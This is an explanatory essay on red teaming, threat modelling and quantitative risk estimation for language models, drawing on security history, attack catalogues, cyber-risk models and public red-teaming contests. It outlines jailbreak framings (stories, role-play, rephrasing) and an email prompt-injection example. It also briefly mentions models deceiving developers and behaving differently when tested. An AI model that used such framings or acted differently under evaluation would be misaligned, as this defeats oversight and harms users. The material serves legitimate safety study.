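# Red teaming, monitoring and incident reporting as safety evaluation for language models

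## What security engineering brought to the evaluation of language models

Red teaming, monitoring and incident reporting are ways to find out how a computer system can fail and to learn from the failures that happen. Developers, governments and outside researchers now apply them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write by predicting the next piece of text from the text so far. Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary who tries to make it fail. Most of these practices, including red teaming, come from computer security, which has more than fifty years' experience of defending ordinary software against attackers. People who evaluate language models have adopted security engineers' vocabulary along with their methods, and have inherited an old argument about how much a break-in test can prove.

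### Risk and its vocabulary

Suppose a company offers a chatbot to the public and must not let it help anyone make a weapon. A security engineer starts with the asset, the thing that needs protecting. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) count the model, its training data, the computers it runs on and its functions among the assets of an AI system. In the weapon case, the lives of the people the weapon could kill are the most important asset, and they lie outside the company. The adversary is the person who wants the chatbot's help.

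A flaw is a weakness in the model, or in the system around it, that can lead to harm. In ordinary software it is usually called a vulnerability. Suppose a chatbot refuses a plain request for instructions but answers when a user puts the same request in a story. The flaw is that the chatbot answers the second version, and the story is an exploit, a method that takes advantage of the flaw. Exploits that get past a model's refusals are also called jailbreaks. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse or failure less likely or less harmful, such as training the model to refuse or running a second program that screens its answers. Neither works every time, and the risk that remains with safeguards in place is called residual risk.

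Risk analysis estimates what could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. NIST, the US standards agency, breaks a classic risk assessment into threats, vulnerabilities, impact and the likelihood that a threat will exploit a vulnerability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which adapts its steps from the international standards body ISO, includes a further step, risk evaluation, in which an organisation compares its estimate with criteria that it fixed beforehand. The criteria need to come first because a company that sets its limit after seeing the test results can always choose one that its product meets. This limit is the risk tolerance, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the level of risk that an organisation is willing to accept. The report lists red teaming among the methods of risk analysis and evaluation. Red teaming can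 improve the company's estimate of the risk, but somebody has to act on the findings to reduce it.

Risk mitigation means acting on risks. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) calls this risk treatment and includes in it choosing, installing and evaluating countermeasures, so a company that adds a filter to its chatbot must also check that the filter works. In the same framework, risk governance covers the rules for decision-making, responsibility, authority and accountability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes it as "who does what, and who verifies how it is done". For the chatbot, this means settling who may stop a release, which test results that person must see first, and whom they answer to if the decision turns out badly. One reason to settle this early is that a firm under commercial pressure from competitors may otherwise let its safety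 practices gradually weaken.

### Tiger teams and the trouble with patching

Pendleton, Gupta and Majumdar, in *Red Teaming is a Critical Thinking Exercise*, trace the "red" in "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) dates American usage to the 1960s, when the US military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate threats from the Soviet Union.

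Time-sharing created a security problem for computers in the 1960s. Earlier machines had run one person's program after another, but time-sharing systems let several people work at once from separate terminals, with all their programs and data side by side in main memory. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) recounts how Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a conference in 1967 that users' programs "must be considered to be hostile". By then the Rand Corporation, a research institute, had carried out trial break-ins on early time-sharing systems for the government. In 1970 a Defense Department task force under Rand's Willis Ware reported that operating systems were too large and complex for anyone to test every condition that might arise.

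The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a single machine, and it commissioned a panel to plan the necessary research. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), found that existing systems offered limited protection against accidental violations and virtually none against deliberate attack, because their designers had assumed that any violation would be an accident. "Tiger teams", groups of experts who tried to break in, had succeeded in every known case.

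Anderson nonetheless doubted the value of these teams as a test. Their results depended heavily on the members' skill and experience. Even if the owner repaired every flaw a team found, nobody could be sure that the team had found them all. If a team found none, one could conclude only that the system's security was "unknown".

Karger and Schell (1974) reached the same view in *Multics Security Evaluation* after breaking into Multics, a time-sharing system whose designers had made security a goal from the start. The two Air Force officers found weaknesses in its hardware, its software and the procedures around it. They wrote that a tiger team can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that none do. They held that patches and add-ons could not make the operating systems of the time secure, and that these systems needed to be rebuilt around a "reference monitor", a component that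 checks programs' attempts to access data. The monitor had to check every attempt, resist tampering and be small enough for engineers to prove it correct.

In their retrospective, *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) describe some of the circumstances. Honeywell, which sold Multics, had turned down an Air Force proposal for improvements because it considered the system secure enough already, and the Air Force ordered the break-in to produce evidence that it was not. As an experiment, the two men also hid a trap door, a secret and in this case harmless way past the controls, in the copy of Multics used for development. Honeywell unknowingly shipped the trap door to the Pentagon. Nobody discovered it until about a year after the 1974 report was published, although the report contained a hint of it.

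The approach these two authors attacked was later called "penetrate and patch". *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994) describes the task as unending in most cases. The two objected to concluding that no flaws exist because a team found none, not to testing itself. Both granted that such tests find flaws worth repairing, and by 2002 one of them was working in an ethical hacking laboratory at IBM.

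### The words reach language models

People applied security thinking to language models before they adopted its vocabulary. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. In 2021 the USENIX Security Symposium, an established computer security conference, published a method for extracting training data from large language models. In 2022 a widely cited paper by Deep Ganguli and colleagues used the phrase "red teaming language models" in its title. The term "prompt injection" also dates from that year, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Prompt injection happens when a model treats text from an untrusted source, such as a web page it is reading, as an instruction.

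The term "red teaming" reached the wider public in 2023. That August the White House co-hosted a red-teaming competition at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that the challenges included getting a model to insist on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem and to reveal a fake credit card number. In October President Biden made red teaming part of government oversight with an executive order that required developers of models posing a serious risk to national security or public health to share the results of all their "red-team safety tests". *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) records that the order did not last.

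By the time of the DEF CON event, the term "red teaming" had a loose meaning. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) explains that in computer security, a red team models a particular adversary and maps a system's weaknesses from that adversary's point of view. Most of the DEF CON entrants typed prompts to see what would happen, which some experts consider closer to stress testing, according to CSET.

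*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) examined 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones, all taken from an earlier review. None of the conventional papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported a vulnerability analysis stage. Papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do, and by 2023 Google and NVIDIA had described broader exercises that included attempts to steal a model. But *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) found no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red teaming.

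### Where a language model differs from ordinary software

Part of the difficulty is that language models lack the kind of specification security engineers usually start with. A system fails when it departs from that specification. The Air Force's central rule, for example, was that nobody could read a file above their clearance. No such rule separates a chatbot's good answers from its bad ones. A pharmacology student and a would-be poisoner may ask the same question about how a toxin affects the nerves, and whether an answer is right depends on how much detail it gives and what else the person could do with it. Developers write guidelines and rely on people or other models to judge the results. They also cannot work out a model's behaviour by reading its code, as programmers often can with ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues observe that models succeed and fail in ways people do not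 predict, and that the cause of a failure is often hard to establish afterwards.

A chatbot's answers also vary because it typically picks each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can draw a refusal one time and an answer the next. If a certain request produces weapon advice once in a thousand tries, a tester who sends it a hundred times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. A new model or a new set of instructions can also change behaviour while the application's code stays the same, so *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that evaluators attach version numbers to their security tests.

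Flaws in language models are also harder to fix than those in ordinary software. In an SQL injection, an old attack on websites, the attacker types a database command into a form meant for data. Programmers can stop this by changing how the program passes the text to the database, so that the database never treats it as a command. A language model has no such boundary between commands and data, so David C expects that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. Ordinary computing also has a few flaws that are hard to fix, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, but these are exceptions.

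Conventional red teams worry mainly about harm to the organisation that owns the system, such as lost money or reputation. AI red teams also look for harms to people outside the organisation, including attacks with weapons made using a chatbot's advice and many psychological and social harms. A network engineer cannot judge alone whether an answer would really help somebody make a weapon, so Sinha and colleagues advise teams to bring in chemists, virologists or psychologists as needed.

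The last difference, which has almost no precedent in software testing, is that the software itself may be the adversary, because a model that acts on its own may pursue aims its operator did not intend. The nearest equivalent in security is the insider threat, an employee who turns against the employer. Sinha and colleagues thought in 2025 that such systems posed very little risk for the time being, but developers and legislators still plan for them. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, notes that OpenAI's safety framework covers a model's ability and propensity to undermine its safeguards, and that California law counts some cases of a model deceiving its developer as critical safety incidents. Testing for unintended aims runs into the trap-door problem, because a model could behave well in every ordinary test and badly elsewhere.

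Some researchers conclude from this that AI needs its own institutions, with separate centres for reporting flaws and separate rules for testers. Sinha and colleagues disagree, arguing that attackers take the easiest way in, whether through the model or the software around it. They are surely right about attackers of the public chatbot, who might find it easier to steal an employee's password than to manipulate the model, but their argument is weaker when there is no attacker.

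### Security and safety

That case shows the difference between security and safety, which Lin and colleagues define by intent. Security deals with deliberate attacks, and safety with unintended harm. Their example is a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the recipient detect accidental damage. It is useless against an attacker who alters the message and computes a new checksum to match. To guard against that, the sender needs cryptography with a secret key. Evidence that a system survives accidents is therefore not evidence that it survives attack, which was Anderson's complaint about the computers of 1972.

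Misuse is hard to classify under this scheme. When somebody tricks a chatbot into giving weapon advice, they attack the system, but the people harmed have nothing to do with it. Misuse is easier to classify under the broader usage, which Lin and colleagues criticise as imprecise. In that usage, safety means avoiding harm from any cause, and security, which means resisting an adversary, is one part of it. A chatbot that no one can trick may still be unsafe if it gives a sick person wrong medical advice in reply to an honest question.

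Singhal distinguishes safety from security by who sets the standard. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for standards writers, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and society's values determine what is tolerable. A security policy comes from the system's owner. Singhal argues that developers' safety frameworks are security in this sense, because the developer writes the thresholds, draws the boundary around its own model and decides how much protection is enough. Britain made a similar shift openly in 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and turned its focus towards national security and crime.

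The charge is fair about the standard, because a company that finds its chatbot's residual risk acceptable has not shown that the people exposed to that risk would agree. The company's safeguards can still be useful, and Singhal accepts that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can reduce real-world risk.

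## Threat models and estimates of risk

Before a company can say how much risk its safeguards leave, it needs a threat model, a description of what it wants to protect, which harms it wants to prevent, who might cause them, and with what abilities and access. Some researchers then put a number on each part and multiply the numbers to estimate how much harm to expect in a year. Threat models are routine in computer security, but numerical estimates are newer to AI and much more open to dispute.

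### Building a threat model

Suppose a company is about to release a model that writes and runs code, and fears that criminals will use it to spread ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its engineers start with the asset they want to protect, in this case the data and daily business of small firms, most of which have no dealings with the company.

Next, the engineers choose an adversary more specific than "criminals", because a teenager and an intelligence service would want different help from the model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from Rand that grades hacking operations by "operational capacity", from OC1, an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000, to OC5, the most capable states working on a top priority. The engineers might choose OC3, a gang of about ten experienced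 professionals with up to $1 million to spend.

Which safeguards matter depends on how the adversary can access the model. The company's filters apply to every request from an ordinary paid account, but an adversary with its own copy of the model can remove them, so testing the filters does not measure the risk from that adversary.

The engineers then write down the steps the gang must take to cause harm. It must find a firm with an unpatched web server, break in, gain administrator rights, spread to other machines, copy the data out, encrypt what is left behind and negotiate a ransom. Finally, the engineers record the consequence in a unit that allows comparison. For ransomware this is usually money, though an attack on a hospital can also cause deaths.

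### Catalogues of attacks

Engineers can look for threats to a system with a checklist called STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. The name comes from the initials of six threats: spoofing (posing as somebody else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Engineers draw a diagram of the system and ask which of the six could happen at each point. The checklist still works for the software around a language model. It fits the model itself less well, because none of the six threats describes a chatbot that works as built and gives a user dangerous advice.

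Unlike STRIDE, which lists what can go wrong, ATT&CK lists what attackers do. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains this catalogue and describes it as "grounded in real-world observations" (MITRE, 2026). The catalogue is organised by tactics, which are an attacker's aims, such as getting into a network. Each tactic includes techniques for achieving it, such as sending an email with a malicious attachment. For years the main catalogue had 14 tactics, but in April 2026 MITRE split "defense evasion" into hiding from the defences and disabling them, according to the security company SCYTHE. Risk models that follow the old list therefore need updating.

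ATLAS is MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI. It uses the same layout and adds two tactics, which are explained in *MITRE ATLAS*, a guide from the training firm CyberDefenders. "AI model access" distinguishes sending questions to a public service from holding the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. "AI attack staging" covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to practise on. Some ATLAS techniques come from research and not from real break-ins, so in 2025 MITRE began to grade the evidence for each. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the grade "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting.

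Programmers who build products on language models more often start from a shorter list. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its list of the ten leading risks to websites, published a similar list for language model applications in 2023 and revised it for 2025. Prompt injection is first on the list. Another entry, "excessive agency", covers giving a model more tools or permissions than its task requires.

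NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides a common vocabulary for attacks. It classifies them by the type of machine learning, the stage of the model's life at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its terms include evasion (giving a model an input that makes it err), poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), privacy breaches, and abuse (turning a system to the attacker's own purposes).

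*Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts threats by whether they arise in the input, the model, the tools around it or the output. Its example of why this helps is a leak in which ChatGPT showed users parts of other people's chat histories. The cause was a flaw in an open-source software library, which engineers looking only at the model would have missed.

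### Microsoft's five parts

A catalogue lists methods, but engineers still have to connect a method to a person and a harm. Microsoft's red team does this with a fixed set of categories it calls an ontology. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the ontology with an assistant that summarises a user's emails.

| Part | What it records | In the email example |
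|---|---|---|
| System | The complete model or application under test | The email assistant |
| Actor | The person whom the testers imitate | A scammer |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods and the exact steps | The scammer sends an email with hidden instructions to the assistant |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | The model often cannot tell its developer's instructions from the text of an email |
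| Impact | What follows from the attack | The assistant displays a malicious link, and a user who clicks on it may lose data or install malware |

The team takes its tactics and techniques from ATT&CK and ATLAS where it can. Access has no separate row, and appears in the team's case studies as the first tactic of the attack. The actor need not be hostile, since the testers also play ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. The security engineer's format therefore also covers some of the harms that section 1 put under safety.

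Although impact is the last part, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting there and working backwards to the paths that lead to it. A team that starts with its favourite attacks may find many ways to make a model misbehave, none of which matter. Impact also depends on the product, so the same model carries much more risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps people write stories.

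### Finding the step that a model makes cheaper

A model's overall score on a hacking test does not show how much easier the model makes an attack. Suppose an attack takes a gang 100 days of work: 60 to find a way in, 5 to write a convincing email and 35 for everything else. A model that halves the work on the email saves 2.5 days, while one that halves the work of finding a way in saves 30. To tell these two models apart, evaluators have to test each step of the attack separately.

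The best-known list of steps in a cyberattack is the "kill chain" of Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer. Its seven stages are reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious software), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives, such as stealing files. Google DeepMind built its framework for AI-assisted attacks on this chain and on ATT&CK. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with accounts of past break-ins, and chose seven typical attacks, including phishing, malware and denial of service.

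The DeepMind team looked for bottlenecks in each attack, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise. They used records of real intrusions and asked experts to estimate the relative resources each stage required in historical cases. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that a stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least a tenth of the attack's total resources. The team proposes to track the resources these attacks require as models improve, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

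The team then gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished hacking challenges that matched the bottlenecks. In each one, the model had to find a hidden piece of text using at most 30 commands. It solved 11 of the 50, including four of the eight easy challenges and one of the twelve hard ones. It succeeded 40 per cent of the time at operational security (avoiding detection) and about 6 per cent of the time at exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities. They also found that evaluators had concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected evasion, where the model did better.

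Their verdict on the model was soon out of date. On Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20 per cent in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved at least 55 per cent later that year. The method has lasted better, but most published results are success rates, which don't measure cost. If a model solves 40 per cent of evasion puzzles, somebody still has to judge how many days that would save a real gang.

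### SaferAI's models of cybercrime

SaferAI, a French non-profit, tries to estimate expected harm from test scores. The basic method appears in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which splits a cyberattack into six steps. The first two are the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year. The next three are probabilities of success, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The sixth is the damage in dollars.

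Murray and colleagues applied this pattern to nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur's invoice fraud to espionage by a leading state. They first estimated each scenario's "baseline", the harm expected if attackers got no useful help from AI. In the scenario they published in full, OC3 gangs break into small and medium-sized firms through a flaw in a web application, steal their data and encrypt it.

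The number of gangs shows how much guesswork goes into a single figure. The researchers began with about 700 "affiliates", the groups and individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware that they rent from others. They assumed that some 200 of these were gangs of about ten people, that 40 per cent of the gangs attacked firms of the right size, that 40 per cent of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29 per cent of the remainder got in through a software flaw. That left about ten gangs. For attempts per gang they had three estimates, 150, 350 and 400 a year, and chose 200. They then gave each of nine steps a chance of success, from 50 per cent for running malicious code to 90 per cent for collecting the data, and multiplied them to get 6.4 per cent. With damage of about $0.8 million per successful attack, the baseline is:

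10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task in Cybench or in BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their reasons and answered again, in what is called a Delphi study. Even one scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in the role of five different specialists.

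The AI of late 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in the amateur fraudster scenario. In some scenarios, AI mainly increased the number of attacks, while in others it mainly made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

The two exceptions, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, look partly like products of the method. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI would hinder a skilled attacker. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded the highest values and lowered the average. On the scenario that both humans and simulated experts assessed, their probabilities were within 6 per cent of each other on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in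 risk was sometimes more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which group is more accurate, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

Some of the tests are also only loosely related to the crimes. Neither benchmark measures persuasion, so the researchers tied the chance of a successful ransom negotiation to Cybench, reasoning that its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well an attacker can encrypt files.

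### A calculation with safeguards

SaferAI assumes in its estimates that attackers can use a model's full capabilities, because people still find ways past the safeguards of leading models. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to include the safeguards in its estimate, since they are the part it controls. The following numbers are invented to show how such a calculation works.

| Factor (invented numbers) | Central value | Low | High |
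|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to use the model for an attack, per year | 1,000 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 10% | 2% | 50% |
| Added chance that the attack succeeds because of the model's help | 5 points | 1 point | 25 points |
| Harm per successful attack | $1 million | $200,000 | $5 million |

With the central values, 100 of the 1,000 attempts get past the safeguards. The model's help turns five of those from failures into successes, and the expected harm is $5 million a year. The third factor counts only the difference the model makes. If a gang would succeed in 10 per cent of its attacks without the model and 15 per cent with it, the added chance is 5 percentage points. Using the full 15 per cent would attribute to the model attacks that would have succeeded anyway.

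Nobody would know these values exactly. The table's low values are a fifth of the central ones and its high values are five times the central ones, which is a modest range for questions like these. Multiplying the four low values gives $8,000 a year, and multiplying the four high values gives about $3.1 billion.

The four factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so analysts use a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each factor, multiplies the four values, and repeats this many thousands of times. If each factor has a 90 per cent chance of lying within its range, its values form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the four factors vary independently, then 90 per cent of the results fall between about $200,000 and $125 million, a more than 600-fold difference.

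The central estimate is $5 million, but a few very large results pull the average above $30 million. A company with a limit of $20 million a year could therefore find its model acceptable or unacceptable depending on which figure it used.

Real estimates are similarly spread out. SaferAI used simulated experts to estimate total annual losses from ransomware against smaller firms by attackers using the AI of late 2025. The range was about $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, with a most likely value near $103 million. The top is about 200 times the bottom, even though ransomware is common and well studied.

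### What the numbers rest on

Ransomware is common enough that researchers can check their estimates against real-world data. Murray and colleagues calculated the income that their figures implied for gang members, extended this to all ransomware criminals and got about $600 million a year in ransoms. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, had counted $813 million for 2024. But the data are incomplete, because victims often don't report attacks and criminals don't report their failures. Attempt counts may also be inflated. One published count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022 would have meant about 160,000 attempts a year for each criminal, and the researchers suspected that such counts include every phishing email.

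Rare catastrophes leave almost no record from which to estimate their probability. The absence of attacks does set an upper limit, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues note for biological weapons. If a certain kind of attack has not happened in 30 years, an annual chance of nearly 10 per cent is still compatible with that history at the usual 95 per cent confidence. But a limit of 10 per cent is little help in determining whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million. Most of the record also predates models capable of helping attackers.

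Civil aviation does set numerical limits for catastrophes. American regulators require that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate such a rate partly from tests of individual components, which don't change their behaviour to get round a safety measure as criminals do. The ransomware group Cl0p was known for both stealing and encrypting data, and now increasingly just steals it. In the invented example, a company that halved the chance of getting past its safeguards would halve the calculated expected harm, but a gang could respond by trying twice as often or moving to another company's model. Defenders adapt too, but SaferAI's models leave out any new defences they might adopt.

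Multiplying probabilities can also mislead when the steps depend on one another. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled enough to succeed at all nine steps of an attack and the other half fail at every step. Each step then has a success rate of 50 per cent. Multiplying the nine rates gives a 0.2 per cent chance that an attack succeeds, yet half the gangs succeed. SaferAI's method guards against this by asking experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the one before, so a careful expert would answer 50 per cent for the first step and 100 per cent for the rest. This works if experts can keep the condition in mind, which is hard when a gang repeats the same step several times in one attack. The models also include only one path through each attack, so they may not account for a gang that fails at one step and finds a way round it.

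The factors can also be correlated. A more capable model might attract more criminals, give them more help and let them do more damage. If the four factors in the invented example rose and fell together, the 90 per cent range would widen from $200,000–$125 million to the full $8,000–$3.1 billion.

Developers can measure some factors directly. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) give a model the same prompt many times and record how often each answer appears. They multiply each answer's frequency by the loss it causes and add the results to get the expected loss. If two answers in a hundred were bad and each cost a bank $500, the expected loss would be $10 per use. But rare answers may never appear in the sample, and nobody can foresee every prompt that users will type. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also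 report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Test results may therefore understate what a model can do.

### The case for numbers

The usual alternative to these calculations is a verbal rating, which has most of the same weaknesses. Someone who calls a risk "moderate" has also made assumptions about attackers, safeguards and harm, but has not written them down. Murray, Barrett and colleagues argue that people can see when a numerical forecast turns out wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times the usual damage and losses do not change the next year, its makers know they have something to correct, whereas a forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

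This is a good reply for common crimes but a weaker one for catastrophes, because centuries of experience would not show whether a forecast of one chance in a thousand per year was right. Wide ranges also weaken it, since losses of $50 million and of $1 billion would both fit SaferAI's range for ransomware against smaller firms.

The stronger argument for numbers is that critics can see which assumptions they disagree with. An expert who thinks that far more than ten gangs attack smaller firms through software flaws can change that assumption and recalculate. Comparisons can also be reliable even when the totals are not. In the invented example, if two safeguards cost the same and one blocks twice as many attempts, a company can choose between them without knowing how much harm an attack causes, provided that attackers respond to both in the same way.

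Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe a method from Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) that places likelihood and severity in bands spanning orders of magnitude. These bands suit the quality of the available evidence better than a figure such as $102 million, which looks more exact than it is.

### Threats that nobody listed

A threat model, with or without numbers, shows which threats the engineers considered, but not whether they missed any. A reviewer can see that they planned for ten-person gangs with paid accounts and not for intelligence services with a stolen copy of the model, and can ask them why. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack, because it starts from known attacks.

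The catalogues have the same limit. ATLAS contained 66 techniques in October 2025 and 84 in November, according to the security company Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and about 101 by May 2026. Some of the growth came from a MITRE project on language models and agents, which added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. An engineer who had worked through every entry in October 2025 would have missed the methods that MITRE added a month later.

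## How a red-team exercise is run

In a red-team exercise, people carry out the attack described in a threat model, with the system owner's permission, to see whether it works. Security firms have long run such exercises on computer networks, following a fairly settled order of stages. Exercises on language models keep only some of these stages. They also vary so much in who takes part, how long they last and what access the testers have that a reader learns little from a developer saying only that it red-teamed its model.

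### A conventional engagement

A bank might hire a red team to find out whether a criminal gang could reach its customers' records. Such a job, which security professionals call an engagement, begins with an agreement called the rules of engagement. According to Sinha and colleagues, it covers the scope, the threat model, the legal position and the procedure for reporting flaws. The bank might let the team attack its website and send fake emails to its staff, but not touch the live payment system. The agreement also protects the testers, who could otherwise be prosecuted for breaking in.

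These early choices limit what the team can find. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* points out that lockpicks help a tester checking a bank's doors but look suspicious on one trying to talk their way past the staff. A bank that equips its testers for the wrong attack may have a false sense of security afterward.

The next stage is reconnaissance, in which the team collects whatever an outsider could learn, such as employees' names and the software mentioned in the bank's job advertisements. To scan the bank's machines, the testers run programs that contact each one and list its services. They then compare the list with known flaws and decide which flaws are worth trying, a step that security professionals call vulnerability analysis.

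During exploitation, the testers use a flaw to get into one machine and try to move from there to the customer records. They then write a report with the evidence for each flaw, its seriousness and a possible repair. Sinha and colleagues expect the team to demonstrate the flaw and present its risk fairly, and the bank to work with the team on a remedy. Once the bank has made its repairs, the team repeats the attack. One retest is often enough, because an ordinary program usually responds to the same input in the same way.

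### What changes with a language model

In a red-team exercise on a chatbot, such as one on a bank's website, the developer will probably choose a version of the model, list the behaviour it wants to prevent and recruit testers. The testers ask for something forbidden, and if the model refuses, they rephrase the request, invent a story around it or switch to another language. Software records the conversations, and people or other models label each answer as acceptable or harmful. The developer then retrains the model or adjusts its filters, and the testers try again.

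| Stage | Engagement on a network | Typical exercise on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and rules | Owner and team agree on targets, adversary, limits and legal protection | Developer lists forbidden behaviour, often without naming an adversary |
| Reconnaissance | Team researches the staff and the software | Testers chat with the model to learn what it refuses |
| Scanning and vulnerability analysis | Programs list the services, and the team picks promising flaws | Often missing |
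| Exploitation | Team breaks in and moves towards the target | Testers write prompts that draw out forbidden answers |
| Report | Evidence, seriousness and repair for each flaw | Harmful conversations, often with a success rate |
| Retest | Team repeats the attack | Testers repeat each attack many times |

The retest takes more work because a model's answers vary and retraining can unintentionally change its behaviour on other requests. Someone must then judge whether each answer is harmful. The work can also distress the testers, who may spend days reading abusive or violent text, so Sinha and colleagues advise teams to limit this exposure and offer recovery services.

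These stages are also missing from the research literature. Sinha and colleagues examined 99 AI papers, all of which reported an attack on an AI component. None reported vulnerability analysis, scanning, a break-in to the ordinary software around the model, or a pre-engagement stage, in which the two sides agree on the rules.

Some of these gaps are probably smaller than they look. A researcher who publishes a new jailbreak usually has no client, so there are no rules to negotiate. A tester who runs a standard set of harmful requests to find a model's weak points is doing something close to scanning. The lack of attacks on the surrounding software is harder to dismiss, since anyone who wanted to misuse the bank's chatbot would look there too.

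*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that most exercises start too late. It proposes that red teams start at a project's inception, when they would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and how an adversary might repurpose the finished system. They would continue through design, data collection and deployment until the system is retired. This would make red teaming more like the military planning exercises it is named after.

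### Public contests

The best-known exercises have been open to the public. According to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*, 2,244 people at DEF CON in 2023 each had 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model. They sent 164,208 messages in 21 kinds of challenge. The chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into factual errors, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. Judges accepted 76 per cent of the submissions that tried to make a model produce faulty mathematics.

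According to the organisers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Entrants asked the model to play a role or write a story, or spoke as if they were authorities on a subject. A user who mentions their own opinions could therefore get a biased answer by accident. The organisers also had trouble comparing the eight models, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied complete products with extra safeguards.

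The 2024 contest was smaller and stricter. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people tested a single model, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a filter called WildGuard. They had to find flaws, which the organisers defined as behaviour that departed from the model's published documentation. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) explains that entrants had to show their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, so one bad answer did not count for much.

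McGregor and colleagues use two cases to distinguish a known failure rate from a deeper problem that the developer should disclose. In both cases, lawyers submitted court papers containing precedents that a language model had made up. A single invented precedent might reflect either, and an investigator needs many examples to tell which.

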